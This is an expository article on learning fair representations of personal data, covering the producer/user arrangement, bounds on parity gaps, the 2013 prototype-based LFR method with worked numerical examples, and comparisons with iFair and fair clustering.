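# Learning fair representations with neural networks: cluster assignments and distributed latent codes

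## What a fair representation is and how it is judged

A fair representation is a recoding of data about people that keeps what is useful for prediction and hides a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age. They are studied in machine learning, where programs learn rules from examples. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first method for learning a fair representation. Most later methods use neural networks, which are layered functions whose weights are adjusted during training to improve the output.

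Suppose a credit bureau sells data about loan applicants to a bank, which uses them to predict who will repay. The bureau does not want its data to help anyone discriminate by ethnicity. Deleting the column that records ethnicity is not enough if the other columns predict ethnicity. A US ZIP code, for example, reveals a good deal about it (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024, *10 Years of Fair Representations*). Lenders exploited such links long before machine learning through redlining, the practice of refusing or limiting financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour.

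In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues call this a redundant encoding, meaning that other columns in the data together also reveal the attribute, possibly without anyone having noticed. They cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own answer from his Facebook profile would have hidden very little. The datasets researchers use to test their methods have the same problem. In Adult, a collection of US census records, marital status predicts sex so easily that the experiments in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) left it out.

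X is a person's record, S is the sensitive attribute (here either 0 or 1), and Y is the target, the outcome to be predicted, such as repayment. An encoder is a function that turns X into a representation Z, or code for short.

### The producer and the user

The remedy is for the bureau to sell Z instead of X. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes this arrangement for lending. The credit bureau, as data producer, sees S, trains the encoder and releases only the codes. The bank, as data user, joins the codes it receives to its own records of who repaid and trains a classifier, a function that turns each code into a yes or a no. A government authority can act as regulator and review the producer's figures. The producer does not need to see Y, which helps because repayment histories may be the bank's private property.

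Other papers make the same split under different names. Dwork and colleagues speak of a data owner and a vendor, Zemel and colleagues of an impartial party and a vendor. The split protects against an untrusted user. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, distinguish an indifferent vendor, who maximises accuracy without regard to fairness, from an adversarial vendor, who tries to discriminate. A code that limits the disparity the best-equipped adversarial vendor can produce also limits the indifferent vendor's disparity, which cannot be larger.

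Cerrato and colleagues call this separation the only advantage still unique to fair representations. A single trusted party that both holds the data and makes the decisions can use easier methods. For instance, if it may use S at decision time, it can correct the outputs of a trained classifier, a procedure they describe as provably optimal.

The protection also applies only to classifiers whose only input is Z. A bank that keeps the applicant's address on file could add the ZIP code back as an input, and the protection would no longer apply.

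### What "Fairness Through Awareness" had proposed

Dwork and colleagues described this arrangement before anyone had learned a representation for it. They started from a 2010 newspaper report about x+1, a tracking network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children and some college education, and its median household income was just over $50,000. Capital One used each visitor's group to choose which credit card to show them.

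Their proposal was that people who are similar with respect to the task at hand should receive similar treatment. It takes as its starting point a distance d(x, y) between any two people, 0 for people who are alike for the purpose and 1 for people who are wholly unlike. The network does not place a person x in a group outright. It draws the group at random from a probability distribution M(x), and these distributions must satisfy

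D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y,

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With the usual choice of D, two visitors at distance 0.1 have chances of landing in any given group, or any set of groups, that differ by at most 0.1. Among all the mappings that pass, the network picks the one with the lowest expected loss for the vendor, which is a linear program and therefore quick to solve. Further processing cannot break the condition: whatever the vendor does with the groups, similar people still face similar odds.

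Dwork and colleagues also considered a simpler demand, statistical parity, under which each outcome goes to the same share of both populations, but they judged it insufficient alone. A firm can invite equal shares of two populations to interview while deliberately picking unqualified members of the minority, and later point to their failure. An advertiser can show an offer to equal shares of both populations but choose only people in the majority who will never click. Still, an outcome that satisfies parity carries no information about who belongs to which population, and the rest of this field depends on that property. The Lipschitz condition secures parity only if the two populations are close together under d. For populations that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues proposed imposing parity directly and relaxing the Lipschitz condition for pairs of people from different populations.

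The framework lacked two things needed to handle a stream of loan applications. First, the distance d had to come from outside, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and Dwork and colleagues described justifying its availability as one of the most challenging aspects of the framework. Zemel and colleagues objected that this had, to some extent, turned the problem of fair classification into the problem of finding a fair distance. Second, the linear program produced a mapping only for a fixed list of people, with no rule for new applicants. Part of this difficulty is permanent, because a guarantee for every pair of people is impossible in principle if one can sample the distance on only some pairs, according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018). One then has to settle for a weaker guarantee.

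A learned encoder fills the second gap completely because it is a function that accepts any record. It partly fills the first, because training can adjust how much each column counts towards similarity. The 2013 method, which assigns people to learned cluster centres, both accepts any record and learns how much each column counts.

Zemel and colleagues gave their encoder three aims, which later work has kept. The code should retain as much of X as possible, so that it also serves unforeseen tasks; it should let a user predict Y; and it should hide S. Copying X achieves the first two aims but not the third. If everyone gets the same code, S is perfectly hidden, but the code retains nothing about X and cannot help predict Y. Useful codes lie between these extremes, and how well they can meet all three aims depends on how closely S and Y are associated in the population.

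### Measuring what is left of S

Suppose an encoder assigns each applicant one of three codes, A, B or C, and the two groups, S = 0 and S = 1, are equally large. P₀(z) is the share of group 0 with code z, and P₁(z) is the same share for group 1.

| Code z | P₀(z) | P₁(z) | Absolute difference | Best guess of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | group 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | either |
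| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | group 1 |

A classifier's demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. If the bank approves codes A and B, it approves 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, a gap of 0.20. If it approves only B, the gap is zero. The bank's preference depends on who repays. The producer doesn't control that choice, so it needs to know the largest possible gap.

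Total variation distance supplies one. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, and for a list of codes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P₀(z) − P₁(z)| = ½ (0.20 + 0.00 + 0.20) = 0.20.

Balanced accuracy measures how well a predictor can guess S from Z. It is the average of the percentages of group 0 and group 1 that the predictor classifies correctly. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because, if nine in ten applicants are men, always guessing "man" is 90% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. The best possible predictor guesses, for each code, the group in which that code is more common. In the table, it guesses group 0 for A and group 1 for B and C. It classifies 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 correctly, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.60.

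In the simplest case, Z has the same distribution in both groups. A fixed classifier that sees only Z accepts some set T of codes. Since every code is equally common in both groups, so is T, and the gap is zero. This holds whether the bank chose T with a linear formula or a large neural network, and even if it meant to discriminate. Randomising the decisions can't create a gap either, because the gap of a randomised classifier is at most the largest gap among the fixed classifiers it mixes. A representation with the same distribution in both groups is called invariant, and most methods in this field try to produce one.

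Now let the distributions differ. The gap is |P₀(T) − P₁(T)|, and the bank makes it largest by putting into T exactly those codes that are more common in one of the groups. The result is the total variation distance, by definition. A predictor of S is also just a set of codes, those for which it guesses group 1, and its balanced accuracy works out as ½ + ½ (P₁(T) − P₀(T)). The same choice of T makes this largest, so the best predictor reaches ½ + ½ TV. Hence, for every classifier on Z,

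gap ≤ TV = 2 × (balanced accuracy of the best predictor of S) − 1.

In the example, 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. Madras and colleagues give a proof that does not use sets. Any classifier with a gap can serve as a predictor of S if the verdict it gives more often to group 0 than to group 1 is read as the guess "group 0", and the best predictor of S does at least as well. McNamara and colleagues add that the bound cannot be tightened, because a hostile bank can reach it by using the best predictor of S as its lending rule.

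Mutual information, the remaining measure, counts how many bits Z reveals about S:

I(Z; S) = Σ P(z, s) log₂ [P(z, s) / (P(z) P(s))].

The mutual information between Z and S is zero only if they are independent, which again means that Z has the same distribution in both groups. For the table it is about 0.043 bits. S contains one full bit, but even this small fraction of it allows a gap of 20 percentage points, so a small number of bits does not guarantee a small gap. McNamara and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap in terms of mutual information. Here the bound is about 0.24, slightly above the true gap of 0.20.

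All of this concerns the best possible predictor of S. In practice, one trains a probe, a classifier that tries to predict S from finished codes, and it may be less accurate than the best predictor. If a poor probe trained on the table's codes had scored 0.55, the formula would have given a ceiling of 0.10, half the true figure. McNamara and colleagues note that this gives a party that wants a code to look fair a perverse incentive to test it with a weak learner. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) observe that the best predictor is hard to approximate accurately, so they provide a certificate, an upper bound on any classifier's gap that holds with a stated confidence.

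Cerrato and colleagues distinguish two claims that an experiment can support. Fair allocation concerns the gap of a particular classifier trained on Z, while invariance concerns how well S can still be predicted from Z. The bank that approves only code B has a perfectly fair allocation, yet S can still be predicted from its code with balanced accuracy 0.60. Only invariance protects against unfair classifiers that a later user might train on Z. Whether the gap should be zero when the groups differ in Y is a separate and consequential dispute.

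### One unit or many

The codes A, B and C are clusters, and a cluster carries little information about a person. The alternative is a distributed scheme, which goes back to *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). That paper contrasts it with a local scheme, where each thing has its own unit in the network. In a distributed scheme, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

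A code with ten on/off units can represent each applicant in two ways. In a localised code, exactly one unit is on, and it identifies the applicant's cluster, so there are ten possible descriptions. In a distributed code, any combination of units can be on, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible descriptions, and no single unit describes an applicant on its own. In a neural network, the units can also take continuous values, not just on or off.

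*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) compares clustering with distributed codes by counting the regions of the data each can separate. A clustering method needs on the order of N parameters to distinguish N regions, because each region has its own parameters. A distributed code with N parameters can separate up to 2ᵏ regions, where k is the number of active units, because it reuses each unit's parameters in regions that are far apart. This reuse also means that learning about one thing changes the network's estimates for similar things. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions automatically raises its estimate that gorillas do too, because the two animals have similar patterns. If each animal had its own unit, learning about chimpanzees would not change the estimate for gorillas.

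Zemel and colleagues closed their paper of 2013 by calling for distributed codes. Two years later Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, described the 2013 method as a localised representation, argued that clustering held it back, and built a distributed one, with 50 continuous units on the larger datasets. (The 2013 method in fact gives each person a probability for every cluster, which complicates the label.)

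The extra detail in a distributed code makes it useful to the bank, but it also makes it hard for the bureau to judge how fair the code it sold is. With three clusters, a producer can fill in the table above by counting people. With 50 continuous units, counting no longer works because hardly any two people share a code, and Jovanović and colleagues regard computing the two distributions as intractable for neural encoders.

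### The three standard datasets

Zemel and colleagues tested their method on three collections of records, and much of the later work has used the same ones. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) still has all three as its benchmarks. In the 2013 experiments they looked like this:

| Dataset | People | Columns | Target Y | Sensitive attribute S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 14 | income above $50,000 | sex |
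| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | good or bad credit | age |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | any days in hospital that year | age above 65 |

Adult comes from the US Current Population Survey of March 1994. It is by far the most popular dataset in the field. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris and colleagues (2022) found 118 articles that used it, compared with 35 for German credit. They also call its prediction task contrived, with reason, since few institutions need to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000. According to *Retiring Adult* (Ding and colleagues, 2021), that threshold was at the 76th percentile of US incomes overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. When Ding and colleagues lowered it to about $25,000, enforcing parity reduced accuracy noticeably more. If an encoder hides sex on Adult with little loss of accuracy, the $50,000 threshold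 may be part of the reason.

The German credit dataset records loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Its documentation contained wrong code tables, and a single value in the column for sex and marital status covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex. Many papers have still used sex as the sensitive attribute, and Fabris and colleagues advise treating their results as noisy at best.

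Results on the same dataset are often not comparable, because papers choose different sensitive attributes, records and targets. Louizos and colleagues list sex as the sensitive attribute for German credit and age for Adult, the reverse of the 2013 paper's choice, although their plot of the Adult codes marks men and women. Heritage Health, which comes from a prize contest to predict hospital stays, varies most. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) uses 66,813 records, splits patients at age 70 and predicts an index of accompanying illnesses, while *Be Intentional About Fairness!* uses 184,308 people and splits them at 60. In the version that predicts hospital days, only 15% of patients went to hospital, and Louizos and colleagues found that every classifier they tried seemed to predict "no" for everyone. Such a classifier has 85% accuracy and a parity gap of zero.

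## How the prototype method of 2013 works

In Learned Fair Representations (LFR), which Zemel and colleagues published in 2013, the credit bureau describes each applicant by how close they are to a small number of prototypes. A prototype is an invented record with a value in every column, like a real applicant's record, but its values are learned during training.

### From a record to an assignment vector

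Suppose there are K prototypes. To encode applicant n, whose record is xₙ, the bureau measures the distance from the record to every prototype vₖ:

d(xₙ, vₖ) = Σᵢ αᵢ (xₙᵢ − vₖᵢ)²,

where i runs over the columns and αᵢ is a learned weight for column i. A column with weight zero has no influence on the distance. A function called the softmax then turns the K distances into K probabilities:

Mₙₖ = exp(−d(xₙ, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(xₙ, vⱼ)).

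The nearest prototype gets the largest probability. If one prototype is nearer than another by one unit of distance, its probability is about 2.7 times as large, and if it is nearer by four units, about 55 times. The K probabilities form the assignment vector M, which the bureau releases in place of the record. Drawing a single prototype at random with these probabilities gives a sampled cluster label. Some of the reasoning in the 2013 paper concerns this sampled label, but the classifiers in its experiments use the whole vector.

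Zemel and colleagues gave each group its own column weights α because different qualities may matter in different groups. High grades in economics might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports might predict it in another. When they trained the method on the Adult dataset, the weights for women and men differed most on the column that recorded whether a person had never married, which counted for more among women.

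Separate weights also mean that the bureau must know S to encode anybody, and that two applicants who match in every other column can receive different vectors if they belong to different groups. The method therefore ensures similar codes for nearby records only if they belong to the same group.

Two further formulas turn the vector back into something usable:

x̂ₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖ vₖ and ŷₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖ wₖ.

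Here x̂ₙ is the reconstruction, an average of the prototypes weighted by M. Each prototype also has a learned score wₖ between 0 and 1, and the weighted average of these scores, ŷₙ, is the applicant's predicted probability of a positive outcome. The bureau can therefore also use LFR itself as a classifier, an option mentioned in the documentation of AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. With 10 prototypes and 100 columns, training has to find 1,000 prototype values, 10 scores and 200 column weights, which is very few compared with a typical neural network.

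A reconstruction always lies between the prototypes. Edwards and Storkey (2015) point out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that this is a severe restriction for images, because the method would have to rebuild every picture as a blend of a few template pictures.

### The loss

Training searches for the parameters that minimise

L = Az Lz + Ax Lx + Ay Ly.

The three terms correspond to the three aims of hiding S, retaining X and predicting Y:

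- Lz = Σₖ |m₁(k) − m₀(k)|, where m₁(k) is the average of Mₙₖ over the people in group 1 and m₀(k) is the same average for group 0;
- Lx = Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖², the squared error of the reconstructions;
- Ly = Σₙ [−yₙ log ŷₙ − (1 − yₙ) log(1 − ŷₙ)], the log loss, which penalises a score more heavily the more confidently wrong it is.

Lz is twice the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of sampled cluster labels, so it ranges from 0 to 2. It does not include the predictions, because Zemel and colleagues left the final classifier to the vendor.

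The constants Az, Ax and Ay weight the loss terms Lz, Lx and Ly. Zemel and colleagues fixed Ax at 0.01 and tried 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for Az and Ay, as well as 0 for Az. As printed, Lx and Ly are sums over people, whereas Lz compares averages. On the Adult dataset, which has tens of thousands of records, the sums would far outweigh Lz at any of these settings, so the original code presumably divided them by the number of people.

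Zemel and colleagues minimised the loss with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that follows the slope of the loss and estimates its curvature from recent steps. The loss has many local minima, so the result can depend on where the search starts. Edwards and Storkey found that LFR was sensitive to its initial values and settings and often got stuck during training, though they obtained good results with enough runs. In a supplement, Zemel and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes, and found that more prototypes gave better accuracy but worse fairness.

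### One evaluation by hand

This example has four applicants and a single column x, their savings in arbitrary units. The prototypes are currently at v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 2, their scores are w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8, and the column weight is 1 for both groups.

| Applicant | S | x | Y | Distance to v₁, v₂ | M | x̂ | ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.982 | 1.964 | 0.789 |
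| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25, 2.25 | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.238 | 0.272 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 4 | 0.982, 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.211 |

For applicant 3, exp(−0.25) = 0.779 and exp(−2.25) = 0.105, so the probability of v₁ is 0.779 / (0.779 + 0.105) = 0.881. The reconstruction is 0.881 × 0 + 0.119 × 2 = 0.238, and the score is 0.881 × 0.2 + 0.119 × 0.8, or about 0.272.

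The average assignment is (0.259, 0.741) in group 0 and (0.931, 0.069) in group 1. The groups differ by 0.672 on each prototype, so Lz is about 1.34. The squared reconstruction errors add up to Lx = 0.07, nearly all of it from applicant 3. The log loss is Ly = 2.47, and more than half of it also comes from applicant 3, who repaid despite a low score. With Az = 1, Ax = 0.01 and Ay = 1, the total is L = 3.82.

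If the column weight is zero for everybody, all distances are zero and all four applicants get the vector (0.5, 0.5), so Lz = 0. Every reconstruction is 1 and every score is 0.5, which raises Lx to 2.25 and Ly to 2.77. The total still falls to 2.80, so at these settings a code that carries no information has a lower total than the code in the table. If Az is 0.1 instead of 1, the total for the table's code is 2.61, which is lower than the 2.80 for the uninformative code. The optimiser would not stop at either code, since it can move the prototypes, scores and column weights together, but the example shows how much the result depends on Az.

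The uninformative solution can also arise by accident. According to *The Prototype Fairness Illusion*, a self-published study that applied LFR to photographs of faces, distances between raw pixels mean so little that the assignments are nearly uniform. Lz then approaches zero, and accuracy on the target in the study was 52%.

### Why equal assignments force equal scores

In the table, the average score is 0.64 in group 0 and 0.24 in group 1, a gap of 0.40. Zemel and colleagues prove that this gap has to vanish when Lz does. Write N₁ for the number of people in group 1. Their average score is

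(1/N₁) Σₙ Σₖ Mₙₖ wₖ = Σₖ wₖ [(1/N₁) Σₙ Mₙₖ] = Σₖ wₖ m₁(k).

Likewise, the average score in group 0 is Σₖ wₖ m₀(k). If m₁(k) = m₀(k) for every prototype k, the two groups have the same average score.

The proof uses linearity at the first equals sign, where the average over people moves inside the sum over prototypes. This step is valid because a score is a weighted sum of the entries of M, with the same weights wₖ for everyone. It works for any values of the weights, so the result covers every bank that scores applicants with a linear formula on M, including one that chooses its formula in order to discriminate.

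Training never brings Lz exactly to zero, but the same algebra shows that the gap in average scores is at most half of Lz, as long as the scores wₖ lie between 0 and 1. In the example, this limit is 0.67 and the actual gap is 0.40.

However, banks usually turn scores into decisions with a cut-off, which is not linear. Suppose two applicants in group 0 both score 0.6, while two in group 1 score 1.0 and 0.2. The average is 0.6 in each group, but a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 accepts all of group 0 and half of group 1. The distributions of M can differ between groups even when their averages are equal, and a nonlinear classifier can use that difference.

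If the bank receives only the sampled cluster label, the averages m₀(k) and m₁(k) are the complete distributions of that label in the two groups, so the demographic parity gap of any classifier, linear or not, is at most half of Lz. Zemel and colleagues correctly argue from this that a small Lz means little mutual information between the label and S. They also state that the proportion of group 1 in each cluster must then be close to its proportion in the population, but this can fail for rare clusters. A cluster that takes 0.1% of group 1 and practically nobody from group 0 adds only 0.001 to Lz, yet almost everyone in it belongs to group 1. The mutual information stays small only because the cluster contains so few people.

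### In what sense it is neural and semi-supervised

Zemel and colleagues called LFR a discriminative clustering model. Two years later Louizos and colleagues, a group that included Zemel, described it as a "neural network based semi-supervised clustering model". This description may seem odd because LFR has no deep layers and was trained with L-BFGS on records that all had labels.

The method can be called neural because its formulas describe a small network with one hidden layer of K units. Each unit computes the distance to its own prototype, and a softmax converts these distances into values that sum to 1. Two linear output layers follow, one with the prototypes as its weights and one with the scores. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute the gradients that L-BFGS needs, as in any other neural network. The choice of optimiser does not change the kind of function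 that the weights define.

"Semi-supervised" usually means trained on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled records. Edwards and Storkey, whose loss has the same three parts, observe that only the term for predicting Y needs labels, so records without a known outcome can still contribute to the other two. The same is true of LFR, because Lz and Lx do not contain Y. A bureau could train on all its applicants even if it knew the repayment history of only some. The 2013 experiments did not use unlabelled records in this way, so "semi-supervised" describes what the loss allows.

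The clustering resembles soft k-means, in which each record belongs to several cluster centres to different degrees. But a k-means centre is the average of its members, while an LFR prototype is positioned to reduce the weighted sum of all three loss terms. Because the reconstruction term has a weight of only 0.01, a prototype does not have to resemble any actual group of applicants.

### The experiments of 2013

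Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with three other methods on the German credit, Adult and Heritage Health datasets. The baseline was plain logistic regression, which ignores fairness. Fair Naive Bayes, by Kamiran and Calders, changes the training labels. It ranks people with an ordinary classifier, relabels the highest-ranked negative members of the protected group as positive until both groups have the same share of positives, then trains on the new labels. Regularised logistic regression, by Kamishima and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss based on the mutual information between predictions and S.

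The 2013 paper measures accuracy as one minus the average of |yₙ − ŷₙ|, and discrimination as the difference between the groups' averages of ŷ. It describes discrimination as a difference in the proportion of positive classifications, but the formula uses ŷ, the symbol for the score. This matters because the proof above covers average scores, not decisions after a cut-off. Louizos and colleagues later reported both versions. Cerrato and colleagues still use the measure, but compute it at 100 cut-offs and take the area under the resulting curve.

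Zemel and colleagues chose each method's settings on separate validation data, using two rules. One minimises discrimination, and the other maximises accuracy minus discrimination, which they call delta. Under both rules and on all three datasets, LFR reached very low discrimination with fairly high accuracy. Fair Naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on Heritage Health, the largest dataset. Regularised logistic regression was steadier but did not match LFR overall. Zemel and colleagues found LFR's advantage surprising because both rivals work on the classifier directly, while LFR only balances the assignments and must also preserve X.

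Neither rule guards well against useless classifiers. A classifier that rejects every applicant has zero discrimination and wins under the first rule. Delta takes accuracy into account but weights it equally with discrimination, so predicting "no" for everyone on Heritage Health still earns a delta of 0.85. The evidence for LFR is therefore stronger on Adult and German credit than on Heritage Health, where its advantage was largest.

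To check the representation itself, Zemel and colleagues looked for the prototype with the greatest imbalance between the groups. On the Adult test data, the largest difference |m₁(k) − m₀(k)| was 0.0027, and the other datasets gave similar results. This difference is small, but it is for a single prototype. If every prototype were that unbalanced, the total variation distance between the groups' sampled labels would be 0.0135 with 10 prototypes and 0.04 with 30. Even with 30, no classifier on the sampled label could have a gap of more than about four percentage points on those data. Zemel and colleagues also found S harder to predict from M than from the original columns, but they tried only a linear predictor.

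### Consistency

The 2013 paper also introduced a measure of individual fairness, which later work has adopted. It compares each person's prediction with the predictions for their k nearest neighbours among the original records. In the paper, consistency is

yNN = 1 − (1/Nk) Σₙ |ŷₙ − Σⱼ ŷⱼ|,

where j runs over the k neighbours of person n. A value near 1 should mean that similar people get similar predictions. The printed formula has a mistake, because it subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions instead of comparing them one by one. If a bank approves everybody and k = 10, each person contributes |1 − 10| = 9, and the consistency comes out as 0.1 although all applicants received identical treatment. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, corrected what they call a minor bug:

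yNN = 1 − (1/Nk) Σₙ Σⱼ |ŷₙ − ŷⱼ|.

This version gives 1 in the example. It is unclear which version produced the published 2013 results. In those results, LFR had the highest consistency on every dataset. Zemel and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction term, which rewards codes that preserve the original records.

A classifier that gives everyone the same answer gets a perfect score on both consistency and the discrimination measure. Consistency is therefore informative only alongside a measure of predictive quality.

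### The transfer test

Zemel and colleagues tested whether the codes are also useful for unforeseen tasks. They removed age from the Adult records and trained LFR as before, with sex as S and income as Y. They then trained one linear predictor of age on the assignment vectors and another on the original columns. With the assignment vectors, accuracy was less than 7% lower, while discrimination between the sexes was more than 97% lower.

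The second figure follows almost entirely from the proof. Once the average assignments are nearly equal, any linear predictor on M has nearly equal average scores, whatever its target. The main finding is the small loss of accuracy, which shows that 10 to 30 probabilities trained with income as the target still contained a good deal of information about age. The test covers only one new target and doesn't include users who train a predictor more flexible than a linear formula.

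### Prototypes that preserve similarity

Lahoti and colleagues kept the prototypes but dropped the aim of balancing the groups. They motivated this with a search for "Brand Strategist" on Xing, a German job portal. The top ten results passed a statistical test for balance between men and women, yet candidates with similar experience and education ranked fifth and thirtieth. Lahoti and colleagues also objected that LFR needs a binary target and a single protected group specified in advance, and that its three competing aims are too many to reconcile.

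Their method, iFair, computes M with the same softmax, but its output is the reconstruction x̃ = Σₖ Mₖ vₖ, a record with the same columns as the original. The loss has two terms:

L = λ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖² + μ Σᵢⱼ (d(x̃ᵢ, x̃ⱼ) − d(xᵢ*, xⱼ*))².

Here x* is the record without its sensitive columns. The μ term compares every pair of people and penalises any difference between their distance in x* and the distance between their codes, so two applicants who differ only in sex should end up with almost the same code. Training needs neither Y nor a choice of which group to protect, but someone has to list the sensitive columns. If the list omits a neighbourhood column that reveals ethnicity, the loss preserves differences between neighbourhoods. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations usually go unspecified.

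The first comparison of iFair and LFR used 100 artificial data points and changed only their group membership. The iFair codes barely moved, whereas the LFR codes changed markedly, as expected from a method that balances groups. LFR had the smaller parity gap, and iFair had better accuracy and consistency.

On real data the comparison depends heavily on how one chooses the settings. The table gives results for Census Income, a slightly larger version of Adult, with logistic regression as the classifier. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the "Balanced" results, Lahoti and colleagues chose the settings with the best harmonic mean of AUC and consistency.

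| Data and choice of settings | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| LFR, balanced | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| iFair, balanced | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| LFR, consistency only | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

On this dataset, iFair's consistency is only one point higher than LFR's, and its AUC is 11 points lower. These results don't support the conclusion of Lahoti and colleagues that iFair has significantly better individual fairness than LFR at equal or better utility. The German credit results support it more, since iFair has higher consistency (0.85 versus 0.77) and accuracy (0.73 versus 0.71), though its AUC is lower (0.59 versus 0.64).

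The LFR rows show that without selection for parity, the method can leave a wider parity gap than the untreated records, 0.26 against 0.19. Selecting for consistency alone gives a perfect consistency score of 1.00, but the classifier then ranks people hardly better than chance. The low discrimination in the 2013 results came from both the loss and selection rules that favored low discrimination.

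### Balanced clusters as an end in themselves

Fair clustering, a separate line of work, also balances groups but makes no prediction. Its output is clusters, which an analyst might use to segment customers or add to a dataset as an extra column. In *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (2017), Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues colour each person red or blue by group and define a cluster's balance as the smaller of the ratios red/blue and blue/red. Balance ranges from 0, for a cluster of a single colour, to 1, for a cluster with equal numbers of each. The balance of a clustering is that of its least balanced cluster.

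The algorithm works in two stages. Suppose there are as many red points as blue ones and every cluster should have balance 1. The first stage pairs each red point with a blue one so that the longest distance within any pair is as short as possible. These pairs are fairlets, the smallest groups that are balanced on their own. The second stage runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on one point from each pair and puts the other point in the same cluster. Any union of balanced pairs is balanced, so the ordinary algorithm doesn't need the colours as input.

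To achieve balance, fairlet clustering may assign a person to a cluster whose centre is not the nearest. LFR's softmax always gives the most weight to the nearest prototype, and training achieves balance by moving the prototypes and reweighting the columns. LFR can therefore encode a new applicant immediately, while fairlet clustering divides up a fixed list of people, as the linear program of Dwork and colleagues did.

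Fairlets instead come with a guarantee on quality. When the aim is to minimise the largest distance from any point to its centre, the balanced clustering keeps that distance within 3 times the best possible, or 4 times when the required balance is less strict, such as one to two. LFR has no such guarantee, because its optimiser may stop at a poor local minimum. Finding the best fairlets is NP-hard once the permitted ratio is one to three or looser, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases.

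Chierichetti and colleagues tested the algorithm on samples of 600 to 1,000 records from three datasets, with two clustering objectives each. In four of the six cases, ordinary clustering produced clusters containing only one group as the number of clusters grew. The fairlet method kept the balance at 0.5 or above but did worse on the clustering objectives. A balance of 0.5 is much weaker than parity. With two equally large groups, one cluster could be two-thirds red and the other two-thirds blue, and a bank that accepted only the first cluster would have a gap of 33 percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates.

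Deep fair clustering applies the idea to codes from a neural network trained together with the clusters. Zhang (2024) shows in *From Discrete to Continuous* that the different-looking fairness criteria of four such methods all imply zero mutual information between cluster and sensitive attribute. For LFR's sampled label, this is the same condition as Lz = 0.

Zhang also points out that perfectly balanced clusters can meet this condition even when the network's code Z reveals S completely. The cluster C is computed from Z, and processing cannot add information, so I(C; S) ≤ I(Z; S). This means that if Z reveals nothing about S, neither do the clusters. Zhang therefore penalises I(Z; S) during training, so that the code remains fair when someone uses it for a different task.

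## What cluster assignments can carry and what they let through

Louizos and colleagues raised two objections to LFR in 2015. First, a method restricted to clusters cannot use the representational power of a distributed code. Second, the fairness term Lz compares only the groups' average assignments, so the codes can differ between groups in other ways and still reveal S.

Both objections are correct, but they apply to different releases. The bureau can give the bank either one sampled cluster label per applicant or the whole assignment vector M. A label carries very little information and reveals little about S when Lz is small. The vector can carry far more information and can reveal S completely even when Lz is zero.

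### How much a label can carry

A label with K possible values carries at most log₂ K bits about a person, which is 3.3 bits for 10 clusters and 4.9 bits for 30. Ten on/off units have 1,024 possible states, so they can carry up to 10 bits.

The true figure for a sampled label is lower, because the draw adds noise. It equals the uncertainty about the label across all applicants, minus the average uncertainty that remains once one knows an applicant's vector M. For the four applicants in the worked example of LFR, this is 0.97 − 0.45, or about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Applicant 2, whose vector is (0.5, 0.5), is equally likely to get either label.

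The difference in size between the two kinds of code grows quickly with the number of features they must record. Suppose applicants vary in n independent yes/no features, such as owning a home, having children or being self-employed. Applicants who differ in even one feature need different labels, so a localised code needs 2ⁿ clusters, one for every combination of features, while a distributed code needs n units, one per feature.

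| Features | Clusters needed | On/off units needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

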